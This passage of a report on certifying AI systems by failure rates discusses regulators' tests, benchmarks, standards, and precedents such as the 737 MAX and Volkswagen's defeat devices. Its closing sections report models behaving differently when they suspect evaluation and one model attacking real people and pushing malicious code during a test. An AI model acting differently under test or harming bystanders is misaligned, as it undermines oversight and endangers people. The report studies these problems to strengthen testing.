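Regulators also run their own tests. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* (Bit Wise, 2024) draws on interviews with Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process. The company gives the provincial regulator a test account before launch. If officials dislike the answers, the company adjusts the model and the officials test it again, sometimes for several rounds. There is no official account of what they ask. Euronews (2024), citing the Financial Times, describes a company whose model failed the first round for unclear reasons.

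The published pass marks are a minimum. The decisive test uses unpublished questions and, as far as outsiders can tell, has no published pass mark. Keeping the questions secret has advantages, but a company that fails needs to know which requirement it missed. The CAC also publishes only the successful filings, so outsiders cannot tell how many models fail or whether the models that pass are any safer than those that don't.

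The process is long enough that vendors sell help with it. In ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety*, a writer posing as a student founder asked online vendors for help with a filing. The vendors quoted 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (roughly $2,000 to $11,000). Reviews typically took two to five months. One vendor offered to write the documents in 15 working days while the customer improved the model, with a full refund if the CAC rejected the application. In many places a successful filing is also a condition for local subsidies, which gives companies a reason to file besides market access.

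Chinese police describe filing as an entry procedure, not a proof of safety, according to *公安部网安局：生成式人工智能安全，需要我们共同维护* (2026), a report in the business newspaper 每日经济新闻. During 2026 they inspected AI services that had already filed or registered. Most operators had focused on making their models say fewer wrong things but could not show that they controlled how outputs and data were used. The police also say that a company that builds a public service on a filed model must still register the service and carry out its own safety assessment. This requirement would apply to the benefits office if it were in China, and it fits the case for certifying the application as well as the model.

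### AILuminate's hidden questions

MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and researchers, released AILuminate in December 2024. It tests how chatbots respond to hazardous requests in twelve categories, including violent crime, self-harm and privacy. Unlike China's standard, it does not let developers write their own test questions. The first version had about 24,000 prompts. Half were for practice, and MLCommons kept the other half hidden for the official test so that developers could not train their models on it. A group of AI models grades the replies against written rules.

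To earn the top grade, "Excellent", a system must break the rules in fewer than 0.1% of its replies. The other four grades compare its violations with those of reference models. "Very Good" means less than half as many violations as the reference, "Good" means roughly as many, "Fair" means more than 1.5 times as many, and "Poor" means more than three times as many. No system earned "Excellent" in the first results.

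With 12,000 hidden prompts, a system could commit 11 violations and still earn the top grade. The upper confidence bound on its violation rate would then be about 0.15%, and the bound would fall below 0.1% only with six violations or fewer. Results for a single category are less certain because each category has an average of only 1,000 prompts. A system with no violations in a category could plausibly still have a true violation rate of 0.3% there.

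At such low rates, the AI graders' mistakes can easily outnumber the chatbot's. If the graders wrongly flagged one good reply in 500, a flawless chatbot would appear to have 24 violations and would miss the top grade.

The relative grades have a different drawback. If MLCommons replaced the reference models with safer ones, a chatbot could fall from "Very Good" to "Good" without changing. Relative grades help a buyer compare a product with today's market, but a certificate should mean the same thing from year to year. A committee could solve this by converting the grade it wanted into a fixed failure rate.

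ISO and IEC are working on ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard on the quality of generative systems that answer text prompts with text. It belongs to the same series as TS 42119-2, the process standard for testing AI. The new standard could give benchmarks like AILuminate a common method, but someone would still have to decide which result is good enough.

### ISO's draft on how to measure

ISO/IEC DIS 23282 is the closest thing to a general standard for measuring how well language systems do their tasks. DIN, the German standards body, opened the draft for public comment from 4 September to 4 November 2026 (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Davenport convenes the European working group responsible for the draft, which is meant to become both a European and an international standard.

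According to the table of contents that DIN published, one chapter of the document describes sixteen kinds of automated metric, from precision and recall to measures of how closely a generated text matches a reference. Another assigns metrics to nine basic types of task, such as sorting items into categories, ranking them or generating a sequence of words. The longest chapter covers individual tasks, following the families in the ISO catalogue. A further chapter covers systems with several components, which would apply to a chatbot that searches for official guidance before it answers.

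The draft covers the benefits office's needs unevenly. It gives question answering about two pages, half as many as it gives to working out which words in a text refer to the same person or thing. The part on questions and dialogues has headings for answering questions and for generating multimedia from prompts, but none for conversations of several turns. The four human test protocols named in the headings all come from work on speech and sound. In one, listeners hear a word and choose which of two rhyming words it was. The office would have to write its own rules for judging advice, although the draft's general chapters on quality criteria and error criteria might help. The requirements for test data share one page with those for computing resources.

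According to StandICT.eu's *ISO/IEC DIS 23282 AI*, a summary from an EU-funded standards project, the draft standard contains requirements on how to implement the metrics and on the technical resources for an evaluation, along with guidance on choosing and interpreting methods. None of its headings includes a pass mark, so a developer could meet every requirement and still report a very poor score.

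Its rules for BLEU, a score for machine translation, show what it does contribute. BLEU counts how many words and short runs of words a translation shares with a human one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The score depends on details that reports often leave out. An earlier draft, which Davenport presented in September 2025, required testers to specify:

- how many reference translations they used for each sentence
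- whether capital letters counted
- how they split the text into units, which had to be the same for both translations
- whether they reduced words to their basic forms, replaced rare words or ignored punctuation
- the longest run of words they counted (usually four)
- how they combined the scores of separate sentences

With this information, a second laboratory could repeat the calculation and get the same number. The seat-belt regulation specifies the grain size of its test dust for much the same reason.

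The earlier draft also had a rough guide to BLEU scores. Readers usually don't recognise a text scoring below 10 as a translation, and they usually consider one above 40 high quality. News translated into a widely used language typically scores between 30 and 45. Languages whose words take many endings tend to score lower for the same perceived quality, so requiring the same score for every language would be unfair.

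A pass mark based on this score would also be unsafe. Suppose the office has a leaflet translated into English, and the correct sentence is "You cannot claim if you have more than £8,000". A system that wrote "You can claim if you have more than £8,000" would reverse the rule, but eight of its nine words would match, as would most of the longer runs of words. The usual formula gives this sentence about 75, far above the level for high quality, so a committee with a pass mark of 40 would accept it.

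NIST's guidance also focuses on method. In January 2026 the agency published draft practices for testing language models with automated benchmarks. They cover choosing a benchmark that suits the purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. They are voluntary and set no pass mark. The benefits committee could still save a good deal of work by adopting them as its test method and adding only its own questions and limits.

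### What European law leaves open

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, which it doesn't define, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Makers must declare their systems' accuracy, and the metrics they used, in the instructions for use. The article also requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with bodies such as metrology and benchmarking authorities. It doesn't require makers to use a particular benchmark.

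Article 13, as Davenport quotes it, makes the declaration more useful by requiring the instructions to give the accuracy "against which the high-risk AI system has been tested" and any foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. The maker of the benefits chatbot might declare a serious failure rate of 0.4% of conversations and warn that failures are more common when people ask about a recent change in circumstances. But another maker could declare the share of single questions answered correctly, and the office could not then compare the two products. A shared metric would make the comparison possible, even without a pass mark.

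The Act might not cover the chatbot at all. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are eligible for essential benefits. That plainly includes a program that decides claims. It is less clear whether it includes one that only tells people what the rules are, although that program's mistakes can cost a claimant just as much money.

The standards that should fill in the details are late. The standards bodies missed the Commission's original deadline of 30 April 2025. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027 for the listed uses and to August 2028 for AI built into products with their own safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices.

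In October 2026 the Commission cited EN 18286 in the Official Journal, which made it a harmonised standard. An auditor can use it to check whether the maker has procedures for testing and for handling complaints. The standard doesn't limit how many wrong answers a system may give.

A different draft, prEN 18229 on the trustworthiness of AI systems, covers accuracy. The standards bodies registered its accuracy part as a separate project in August 2026. Splitting the draft may help the other parts move faster, but it leaves the part most relevant to measured failure rates at an early stage. According to Davenport, the accuracy clause will repeat the Commission's broad definition of accuracy, and other standards will supply the metrics for each field. The metrics for language systems will come from 23282.

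Even if the committees finish both documents before December 2027, a maker that follows them could still have to decide what "appropriate" means. The benefits office doesn't have to wait for the documents. It can write the 1% limit, the operational profile and the test method into its contract with the chatbot's supplier, and refuse to pay for a product that fails.

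## Who tests and who certifies

If the benefits office writes a 1% limit into its contract, it must also agree with the supplier on who runs the test (all figures for the office are illustrative). The supplier knows the chatbot best but loses the sale if the chatbot fails. The office has no reason to hide failures but may have no one who can calculate a confidence bound.

### The chain behind a certificate

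A certificate usually depends on more than one organisation. A test laboratory runs the test and reports the result. The standard for laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, requires competent staff, impartiality, suitable methods and records detailed enough for someone to repeat the work. A certification body then compares the laboratory's report with the product standard and decides whether to issue a certificate. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for certification bodies, it may not design or sell the products it certifies, and whoever makes the decision must not have carried out the evaluation.

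An accreditation body checks that laboratories and certifiers are competent, and follows a third standard, ISO/IEC 17011. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* (2024), a technical report, describes accreditation as the last level of public control in the system. Public market surveillance authorities can still act against a certified product once it is on sale. The ADAPT Centre's *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act* counts 41 such authorities for AI across 30 European countries.

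iBeta, an American laboratory that tests fingerprint and face recognition, has two such approvals. NIST's laboratory accreditation programme checks it against ISO/IEC 17025, and an industry group, the FIDO Alliance, has accredited it for its own certification scheme. Accreditation covers particular kinds of test. A laboratory accredited to pull seat-belt buckles may keep excellent records and still have no idea how to grade benefits advice.

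### Declaration, certification or approval

A standard can leave the checking to the maker, require a certificate from a third party, or require a government's approval before sale.

| | Maker's own declaration | Third-party certification | Government approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | The maker's own testing | Fees for a laboratory and a certifier as well | Application costs for the maker, staff costs for the public |
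| Speed | Fastest | Depends on the queue at the laboratory | Often slow (Chinese filings typically take two to five months) |
| Independence | None | Partial, if the maker chooses and pays the assessor | Usually the strongest, though officials can come under pressure too |
| Expertise | Knows the product best | Knows testing and has seen rival products | Hard to recruit and keep |

A maker's declaration works best if outsiders can repeat the test without much work. Grading 3,000 chatbot answers at a minute each takes about 50 hours, so a customer or a claimants' group could check a suspicious result, but only if the maker discloses the test method.

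A well-known weakness of third-party certification is that certifiers have a reason to favor the companies that choose and pay them. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment on this problem in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. In the experiment, some factories were instead assigned an auditor at random, a central fund paid the fee, and other inspectors repeated some of the measurements. Auditors working under these rules gave far fewer false reports of compliance, and the factories cut their pollution. The benefits office could copy most of this by choosing the laboratory and paying it directly.

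Government approval avoids that conflict but needs public staff who understand the product. The EU's unit for evaluating AI models had 36 people in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). A unit that size could hardly test every public office's chatbot.

### Europe's assessment routes

For most high-risk uses, the AI Act lets makers assess their own compliance. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, makers of systems for education, employment, essential services and several other areas follow "internal control", which involves no outside body. The procedure, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, requires the maker to check its own quality management system, technical documents, and design and development process.

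Biometric systems, which recognise people by their faces, fingerprints or similar features, face stricter rules. Their makers may use internal control only if they have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an outside organisation designated by a national authority to assess products. In October 2026 EN 18286, on quality management, was still the only harmonised standard for the Act, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Unless more standards arrive before the rules apply, makers of biometric systems will need a notified body for the requirements that EN 18286 doesn't cover. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

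AI in products such as medical devices and lifts follows the assessment route in the law for that product. The 2026 amendments, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), clarify that adding high-risk AI does not by itself require a manufacturer to use an outside assessor. Notified bodies that already work under those product laws must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028.

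"Only a small number" of bodies had been through that process by early 2026, according to Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor that gave no count. This is weak evidence, but Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* also reports that some countries were late in appointing the authorities that designate these bodies.

Even a notified body may never test the product. It assesses the maker's quality system and documents, and runs its own tests only if the maker's tests don't satisfy it. A face-recognition system could therefore get its EU certificate without an outside laboratory repeating any of the maker's tests.

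### When the benefits chatbot would be high-risk

The chatbot's status depends on whether it evaluates people's eligibility or only explains the rules. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page classifies a system intended to decide whether to grant a benefit as high-risk. The Commission's draft guidelines, which were open for consultation until 23 July 2026, also give examples of systems that are not high-risk. One uses anonymised data to match people with suitable support services and pre-fill their applications. Another only works out which official should assess an application.

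A chatbot that recites the savings limit to everyone is probably outside the category, and one whose verdict the office uses in its decision is inside it. The invented chatbot is between the two. It asks a woman her age and savings and tells her that she qualifies, which looks a lot like evaluating her eligibility, although she can ignore it and apply anyway. Having an official review the chatbot's verdicts would not settle the matter because, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains, human involvement alone does not take a system out of the high-risk class under the draft guidelines.

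The answer would affect the maker's duties, including what it must document and declare, but not who checks the system, because benefits systems fall under internal control. The Commission can extend the notified-body route to them, after considering how well internal control works and whether there are enough notified bodies. Until then, an office that wants an outside test has to ask for one in its contract.

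### The precedent in biometrics

The certification of face and fingerprint recognition on phones is the closest working precedent for certifying a language system by its failure rate. Recognition software also learns from data, and nobody can prove that it will recognise everyone. The FIDO Alliance, which develops ways to log in without passwords, certifies these systems based on laboratory tests with real people.

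The tests measure how often a system lets in the wrong person (a false accept) or turns away the right one (a false reject). They also include deliberate attacks with fakes, such as artificial fingers. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sets four levels for components of login devices:

| Level | People in the main test | False accepts | False rejects | Successful attacks with each kind of fake |
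|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 15% |
| 1+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 15% |
| 2 | 25 | 1% | 7% | 7% |
| 2+ | 245 | 0.01% | 5% | 7% |

The laboratory can support a limit of one false accept in 10,000 with only 245 people because it compares everyone with everyone else, which gives 29,890 pairs. Those pairs are not independent, because one person with an unremarkable face might be mistaken for dozens of others. If the laboratory finds any false accepts, it accounts for this by resampling people as well as comparisons when it calculates the bound. If it finds none, it uses a simple formula that treats the pairs as independent, which probably makes the bound too low. A benefits laboratory can't multiply its data by pairing, since every extra question needs another answer and another grade.

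For false accepts and false rejects, the upper confidence bound must meet the limit at 80% confidence instead of 95%. A product exactly at the limit would pass about one time in five. The FIDO Alliance expects makers to aim well below the limits to avoid failing through bad luck. At 80% confidence, the benefits chatbot would need 161 clean answers instead of 299 to support its 1% limit. Needing fewer answers seems a poor reason to quadruple the chance of approving a chatbot that just misses the standard.

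Levels 1 and 2 combine outside testing with a maker's declaration. The maker must claim a rate of at most one false accept in 10,000 and support the claim with its own test data. The laboratory reviews the maker's report and checks that the results are consistent with those of a much smaller test it runs itself. That test uses 25 people, which is enough to expose a wildly false claim but too few to confirm a rate that low. A small benefits office could use the same arrangement, with the supplier running 3,000 test questions and an outside laboratory running a few hundred.

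An optional test requires the system to wrongly reject fewer than 6% of attempts in each of three age groups, two gender groups and three ranges of skin tone. The groups can be as small as about 50 people, so the FIDO Alliance chose 6% to reduce the risk of finding a difference by chance. The limit makes the test fairer to makers but lets smaller differences between groups go unnoticed.

The FIDO Alliance's *Laboratory Accreditation Process* requires laboratories to meet ISO/IEC 17025 and to prove separately that they can test biometrics, even if they already have a general security accreditation. Their testers must also take a course and pass an exam. Such laboratories were scarce at first. Australia's BixeLab was only the second in the world to gain NIST's accreditation for biometric testing, after iBeta, according to Biometric Update's *Australia's BixeLab accredited by FIDO Alliance for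 biometric component testing*.

NIST runs its own face-recognition tests on a larger scale. Developers submit their software, and NIST runs it on images the developers never see. It publishes the error rates but doesn't pass or fail anyone. Its 2019 report on demographic effects covered 189 algorithms and more than 18 million images. For many algorithms, the false-match rate differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. A test with 245 people could easily miss much of that difference. However, NIST tests the matching software, which may be a prototype, while the FIDO laboratory tests the software and camera together, with people in front of the camera. A benefits standard could use both kinds of test, with a national body comparing models on a large hidden test suite and a laboratory testing each office's finished chatbot.

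### What went wrong with the 737 MAX

Aircraft makers in the United States do much of the certification work themselves. The FAA authorises some of their employees to check designs and approve documents on its behalf, while the company still pays them. The FAA has delegated work in some form for decades, and flying has become far safer in that time. The employees also often know the aircraft better than FAA officials do.

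The Boeing 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Faulty readings set it off on flights in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, and both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total. Boeing had classed an unintended activation as a "major" failure instead of a catastrophic one, partly because it assumed that pilots would react quickly. In 2019 the US National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing's simulator tests of this assumption had left out the sensor fault, which sets off several other alarms at the same time.

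During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail surface in one activation, from a maximum of 0.6 degrees to 2.5 degrees. According to a 2020 report by the US Department of Transportation's inspector general, FAA test pilots and flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers did not. An international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently.

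Some of the Boeing employees doing the FAA's checks also felt under pressure. The final report of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) cites a 2016 internal Boeing survey. Of the authorised employees who replied, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

Congress changed the rules in December 2020 but still lets the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers' employees. The FAA now approves these employees individually, and it must validate a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react before it delegates approval of critical design features. The law also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and penalises managers who interfere with the checks. In 2024 an expert panel found that Boeing had reduced opportunities for retaliation against these employees but that some remained,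 particularly in decisions about pay and layoffs.

The MCAS case is a good reason not to let a supplier decide alone which changes to its chatbot are too small to report. A programmer might think a new instruction to "keep answers short" is trivial, but it could make the chatbot omit the exemption for people over 66 from every answer about savings.

### What an assessor needs

The laboratory first needs the exact version and settings that the office will use. For the benefits chatbot, this includes the language model, the hidden instructions, the search software, the stored guidance and the filters that check answers. The laboratory can record a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The office can later compare these fingerprints with those of the installed files.

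The laboratory also needs to control the copy it tests. When a FIDO laboratory tests software that doesn't depend on special hardware, the maker supplies it in a sealed software environment that only the laboratory can access. The maker is not allowed to keep the test images. Language models are harder to hand over, because many run only on their developer's servers. The developer could set up a frozen copy there and give only the laboratory access, although the laboratory would have to trust that nobody was monitoring or changing it.

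Logs let other people check the work. FIDO's test equipment has to record every interaction with the product, and testers can add notes, for example that they have just cleaned a sensor. The benefits laboratory should keep each question, answer, grade, time and error message, including those for any question it had to ask twice because the chatbot crashed. The contract should let the laboratory repeat any part of the test, since a strange result may come from the chatbot or from the laboratory's own set-up.

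Notified bodies under the AI Act have some of these rights. According to CEN-CENELEC, they can get full access to the training and test data where relevant, but access to the model itself only after all other reasonable means have failed. The maker may also depend on another company's model. The amended Act requires makers of high-risk systems and their suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the makers need to comply. If that agreement doesn't cover testing, the maker may be unable to give the laboratory what it promised.

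### What the certificate must state

A certificate that says only "passed" would leave the office unable to tell whether the result applies to its own claimants. The benefits chatbot's certificate might contain these entries:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Product | Chatbot version 3.2, with file fingerprints, model version and settings |
| Scope | Typed questions in English about the office's own benefits |
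| Test | Edition of the standard, version of the suite, and answer key for the rules in force on 1 May |
| Operational profile | 80% on one rule, 15% on several rules, 5% on a recent change in circumstances |
| Serious failures | 12 in 3,000 conversations (0.4%), upper 95% bound 0.65%, pass mark 1% |
| Other results | Failures of any kind in 1.2% of answers, non-answers in 3% |
| Grading | Two benefits officers, with a third for disagreements |
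| Attempts | First attempt, with no earlier failed tests |
| Assessors | Laboratory and certification body, their accreditations, and who paid them |
| Expiry | After a year, or earlier if the rules, model, instructions or settings change |

If the entry for settings would reveal trade secrets, the certificate could give only a fingerprint of the hidden instructions while the laboratory keeps the full text.

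### Auditing a company or testing its product

An auditor can also issue a certificate without testing the chatbot at all. An audit of a company's controls checks whether the company has procedures, follows them and keeps records, while a product test measures what the product does. Bodies that certify management systems work to ISO/IEC 17021-1. Bodies that certify products work to ISO/IEC 17065, which CEN-CENELEC identifies as the preferred standard for third-party assessment of high-risk AI. If the small print under a certifier's logo names one of these standards, a buyer can use it to tell which kind of certification the body was working to.

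CEN-CENELEC recounts how European assessors of medical devices insisted on auditing software makers' full quality systems because nobody can test software exhaustively. That is a good reason to audit, but a laboratory can estimate a failure rate without exhaustive tests. An audit could show whether the chatbot's supplier has a reliable way to update its answers when the benefit rules change, which a test on a single day can't. But the audit could not show whether the chatbot turns away 0.4% or 4% of the people who ask.

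The largest new commitments in the United States are mostly about controls. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. By the same date, each company is to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by then. The pledges are voluntary, set no date for the auditors to finish, and don't require companies to publish failure rates.

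Bills before Congress would give the government a bigger role. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by the news site Transformer in December 2026, compares three proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might gain some of the expertise that the FAA lacked on MCAS. These evaluators would need safeguards against becoming too close to the companies they check.

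Europe is trying to increase the number of assessors. Since July 2026, the amended AI Act has let an organisation apply once for designation under both the Act and a product law, where the product law allows it. This should help bodies that already assess medical devices or lifts, but it won't give them the expertise to recognise bad benefits advice. For now, the benefits office could hire a laboratory accredited for software testing to run the test and calculate the bound, and use its own officers as graders.

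## Preventing systems from being fitted to the test

A certificate for the benefits chatbot is useful only if the chatbot answers claimants as well as it answered the laboratory's test questions. It may do worse with claimants if those questions were in its training data, or if its maker tuned it to the suite. The suite may also contain wrong answers or have become too easy, and some systems behave differently when they detect a test. Teachers face the first two problems too. Davenport points out that language examiners set "unseen translations" because students can memorise a passage without learning the language.

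### Questions the model has already seen

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and this text can include a published test and its answers. Researchers call this contamination. It helps claimants if a chatbot learns the benefit rules from the office's website, but a chatbot that has learned the answers to 3,000 test questions may still get the next claimant's question wrong.

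The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI published in August 2024. In each task, a model receives a bug report from one of 12 open-source projects, and hidden tests check its repair. Developers widely used the set to show how well their models could program, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 and advised other developers to do the same.

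OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the decision. The original repairs were public, so models could have trained on them. To check whether they had, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for 15 turns, adjusting its approach along the way. All three had been trained on at least some of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash, given only a task's ID, reproduced details of both the bug report and the repair.

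GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks required a setting called "edit_only" that the task did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the setting from the software's release notes. An assessor can likewise look for correct answers that nobody could have worked out from the question.

The benefits committee could even plant a few questions about an imaginary benefit in its public suite, with an invented income limit as the answer. A chatbot that later quoted that limit would almost certainly have been trained on the suite. To help honest developers avoid training on the suite by accident, the committee could protect the files with a password and include a "canary", a unique string of characters that developers can search for when they filter their training data.

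### Tuning to a known suite

A maker can fit a chatbot to a test suite without training it on any of the questions. Suppose its programmers try 50 versions of the hidden instructions, all with a true serious-failure rate of 0.6%, and run each version on the same 3,000 public questions. They would expect 18 serious failures per version. If chance affected each version independently, at least one would be more likely than not to show nine or fewer. The programmers would keep that version and might believe they had halved the failure rate. On 3,000 new questions, it would be expected to have about 18 serious failures again.

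A standard can require makers to declare every formal attempt at certification, but it can't count their private practice runs. Assessors can instead look for tuning by comparing results on the known questions with results on new ones of the same kind. A gap is a sign of tuning, but contamination, where the chatbot has memorised answers to the known questions, also causes one. To tell the two apart, an assessor might change the names and amounts in the known questions. A chatbot that has memorised answers should do worse on the changed versions, while one tuned to the suite's subjects may do well on them and fail on other subjects.

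### Faulty and worn-out suites

Besides contamination, OpenAI criticized SWE-bench Verified for having many faulty tests, even though three engineers had checked each task before publication. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each one, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a correct repair didn't need, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for things the task hadn't mentioned. For example, one task described a single bug, but its tests covered three.

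The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole suite, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a good model had trouble with. But those 82 faulty tasks alone make up 16.4% of the 500. A programmer who failed all of them and solved everything else would score 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. That left little room for honest improvement, and a model that had memorized the original fixes could outscore a better programmer. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

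A conformity test with a strict pass mark can tolerate even fewer errors in its answer key. With 3,000 questions and a 1% limit, the benefits chatbot may have at most 20 serious failures. If the answer key wrongly listed eligible people as ineligible on 30 questions, a flawless chatbot would fail, and one that had memorised the key would pass.

In *Pre-Flight*, Brooker and Hughes (2026) describe an easy way to find such errors. Their suite has 300 multiple-choice questions on airport operations and aviation rules. Among the questions that models most often got wrong, they found some where nearly all the models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. They checked the regulations and corrected two keys. Models can also agree on a wrong answer. On a question about where to place safety cones, they followed common practice, which contradicted the source document. A benefits officer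 can use agreement among models to decide which answers to check first, but still has to look up the rule.

A test suite also becomes outdated. If the government introduces a new payment and a tenth of claimants start to ask about it, a suite with no questions on the payment would be too easy. The sign would be a test failure rate that stays low while complaints rise.

### The cars that recognised the test

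Volkswagen's diesel cars are the clearest precedent for a product that performs well only under test. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, had seen reports that European diesels passed laboratory tests but emitted far more nitrogen oxides on the road. It commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars in the United States, at a cost of only about $69,000, according to a presentation by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

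*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes road tests of diesel cars fitted with portable measuring equipment and driven on motorways, in cities and in the hills. Two of the cars also went through the official test cycle in a California laboratory, where they emitted 0.022 and 0.016 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre, about half the legal limit or less. On the road, the first emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the second 5 to 20 times. The road tests began with warm engines, which should if anything have lowered emissions, because a cold start usually increases them.

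WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies two of the three cars tested as Volkswagens. The third, a BMW, mostly met the emissions limit, except in the hills, where it emitted about ten times the limit. This result suggested a diesel car could comply in ordinary driving.

Volkswagen's software monitored the steering wheel, speed, air pressure and how long the engine had been running, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) violation notice quoted in Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. It turned on the full emissions controls only when these readings matched the official test. Volkswagen first blamed a software problem and offered a recall. It admitted the truth in September 2015, after the EPA and the California Air Resources Board (CARB) demanded an explanation, according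 to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, puts the number of cars with defeat devices at nearly half a million in the United States and a reported 11 million worldwide. American carmakers already had to test cars after production, and the EPA tested a few dozen more each year, but neither programme caught Volkswagen. Only a test that the software did not recognise exposed the cheating. Thousands more cars could have been put through the official test, and they would have passed too.

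A gap between laboratory and road emissions doesn't prove that a manufacturer cheated. ICCT reported in 2017 that, across 11 major markets, light-duty diesels that had passed laboratory tests emitted an average of 2.3 times the limits in real use. When Yacobucci wrote, regulators had accused only Volkswagen of using defeat devices in the affair. Other manufacturers may only have designed their engines around the test, but people were still exposed to the excess emissions.

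European regulators had started to address the gap before the scandal. ICCT (2014) mentions a European Commission working group that was preparing to add road tests to the approval of new cars. The tests became binding for new models in September 2017. Under the Commission's Regulation 2016/646, a car could at first emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road, with a tighter allowance to follow. This allowance was generous, but it gave regulators a limit on road emissions to enforce, which they had previously lacked. Since September 2020, Regulation 2018/858 has also required national authorities to check cars already on the market and allowed the Commission to run its own tests.

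### Models that suspect a test

A language model can notice for itself that a situation looks staged, so no programmer has to write it a test detector. Researchers call a model's recognition or suspicion of a test evaluation awareness. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a test in which, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. The figure also appears in 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

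That figure means that good behaviour in these tests is weaker evidence than it would be from a model that took them for real work. It doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of cases, or that it will misbehave in use. It doesn't even show that the model can tell a test from real work. If the same suspicion arose in 96% of real tasks, the model couldn't use it to behave differently in tests.

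cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses a measure that comes closer to behaviour. Anthropic examined the model's internal workings during its audits and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little or nothing about the direction or size of the effect. The choices might have been better, worse or just more cautious.

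Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested are more informative. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that models did more covert harm when researchers suppressed this awareness and less when they strengthened it, so awareness made the models in those experiments look safer than they were.

A model can also behave worse because it believes it is in a test. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. They advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes that nothing is real. Newer models have behaved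 better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this is due to better training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

An assessor can't rely on a model to mention that it suspects it is being tested. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Apollo Research (2026) therefore wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internal workings, so they can detect and change unspoken awareness.

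This is less of a risk for the benefits office than for a laboratory that tests for sabotage, because a question about savings looks much the same whether it comes from a claimant or a tester. A greater danger is that the supplier recognises the laboratory's account and sends its questions to a better and more expensive model. That would be very close to what Volkswagen did, and it could happen without the chatbot detecting the test.

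### Comparing public and private results

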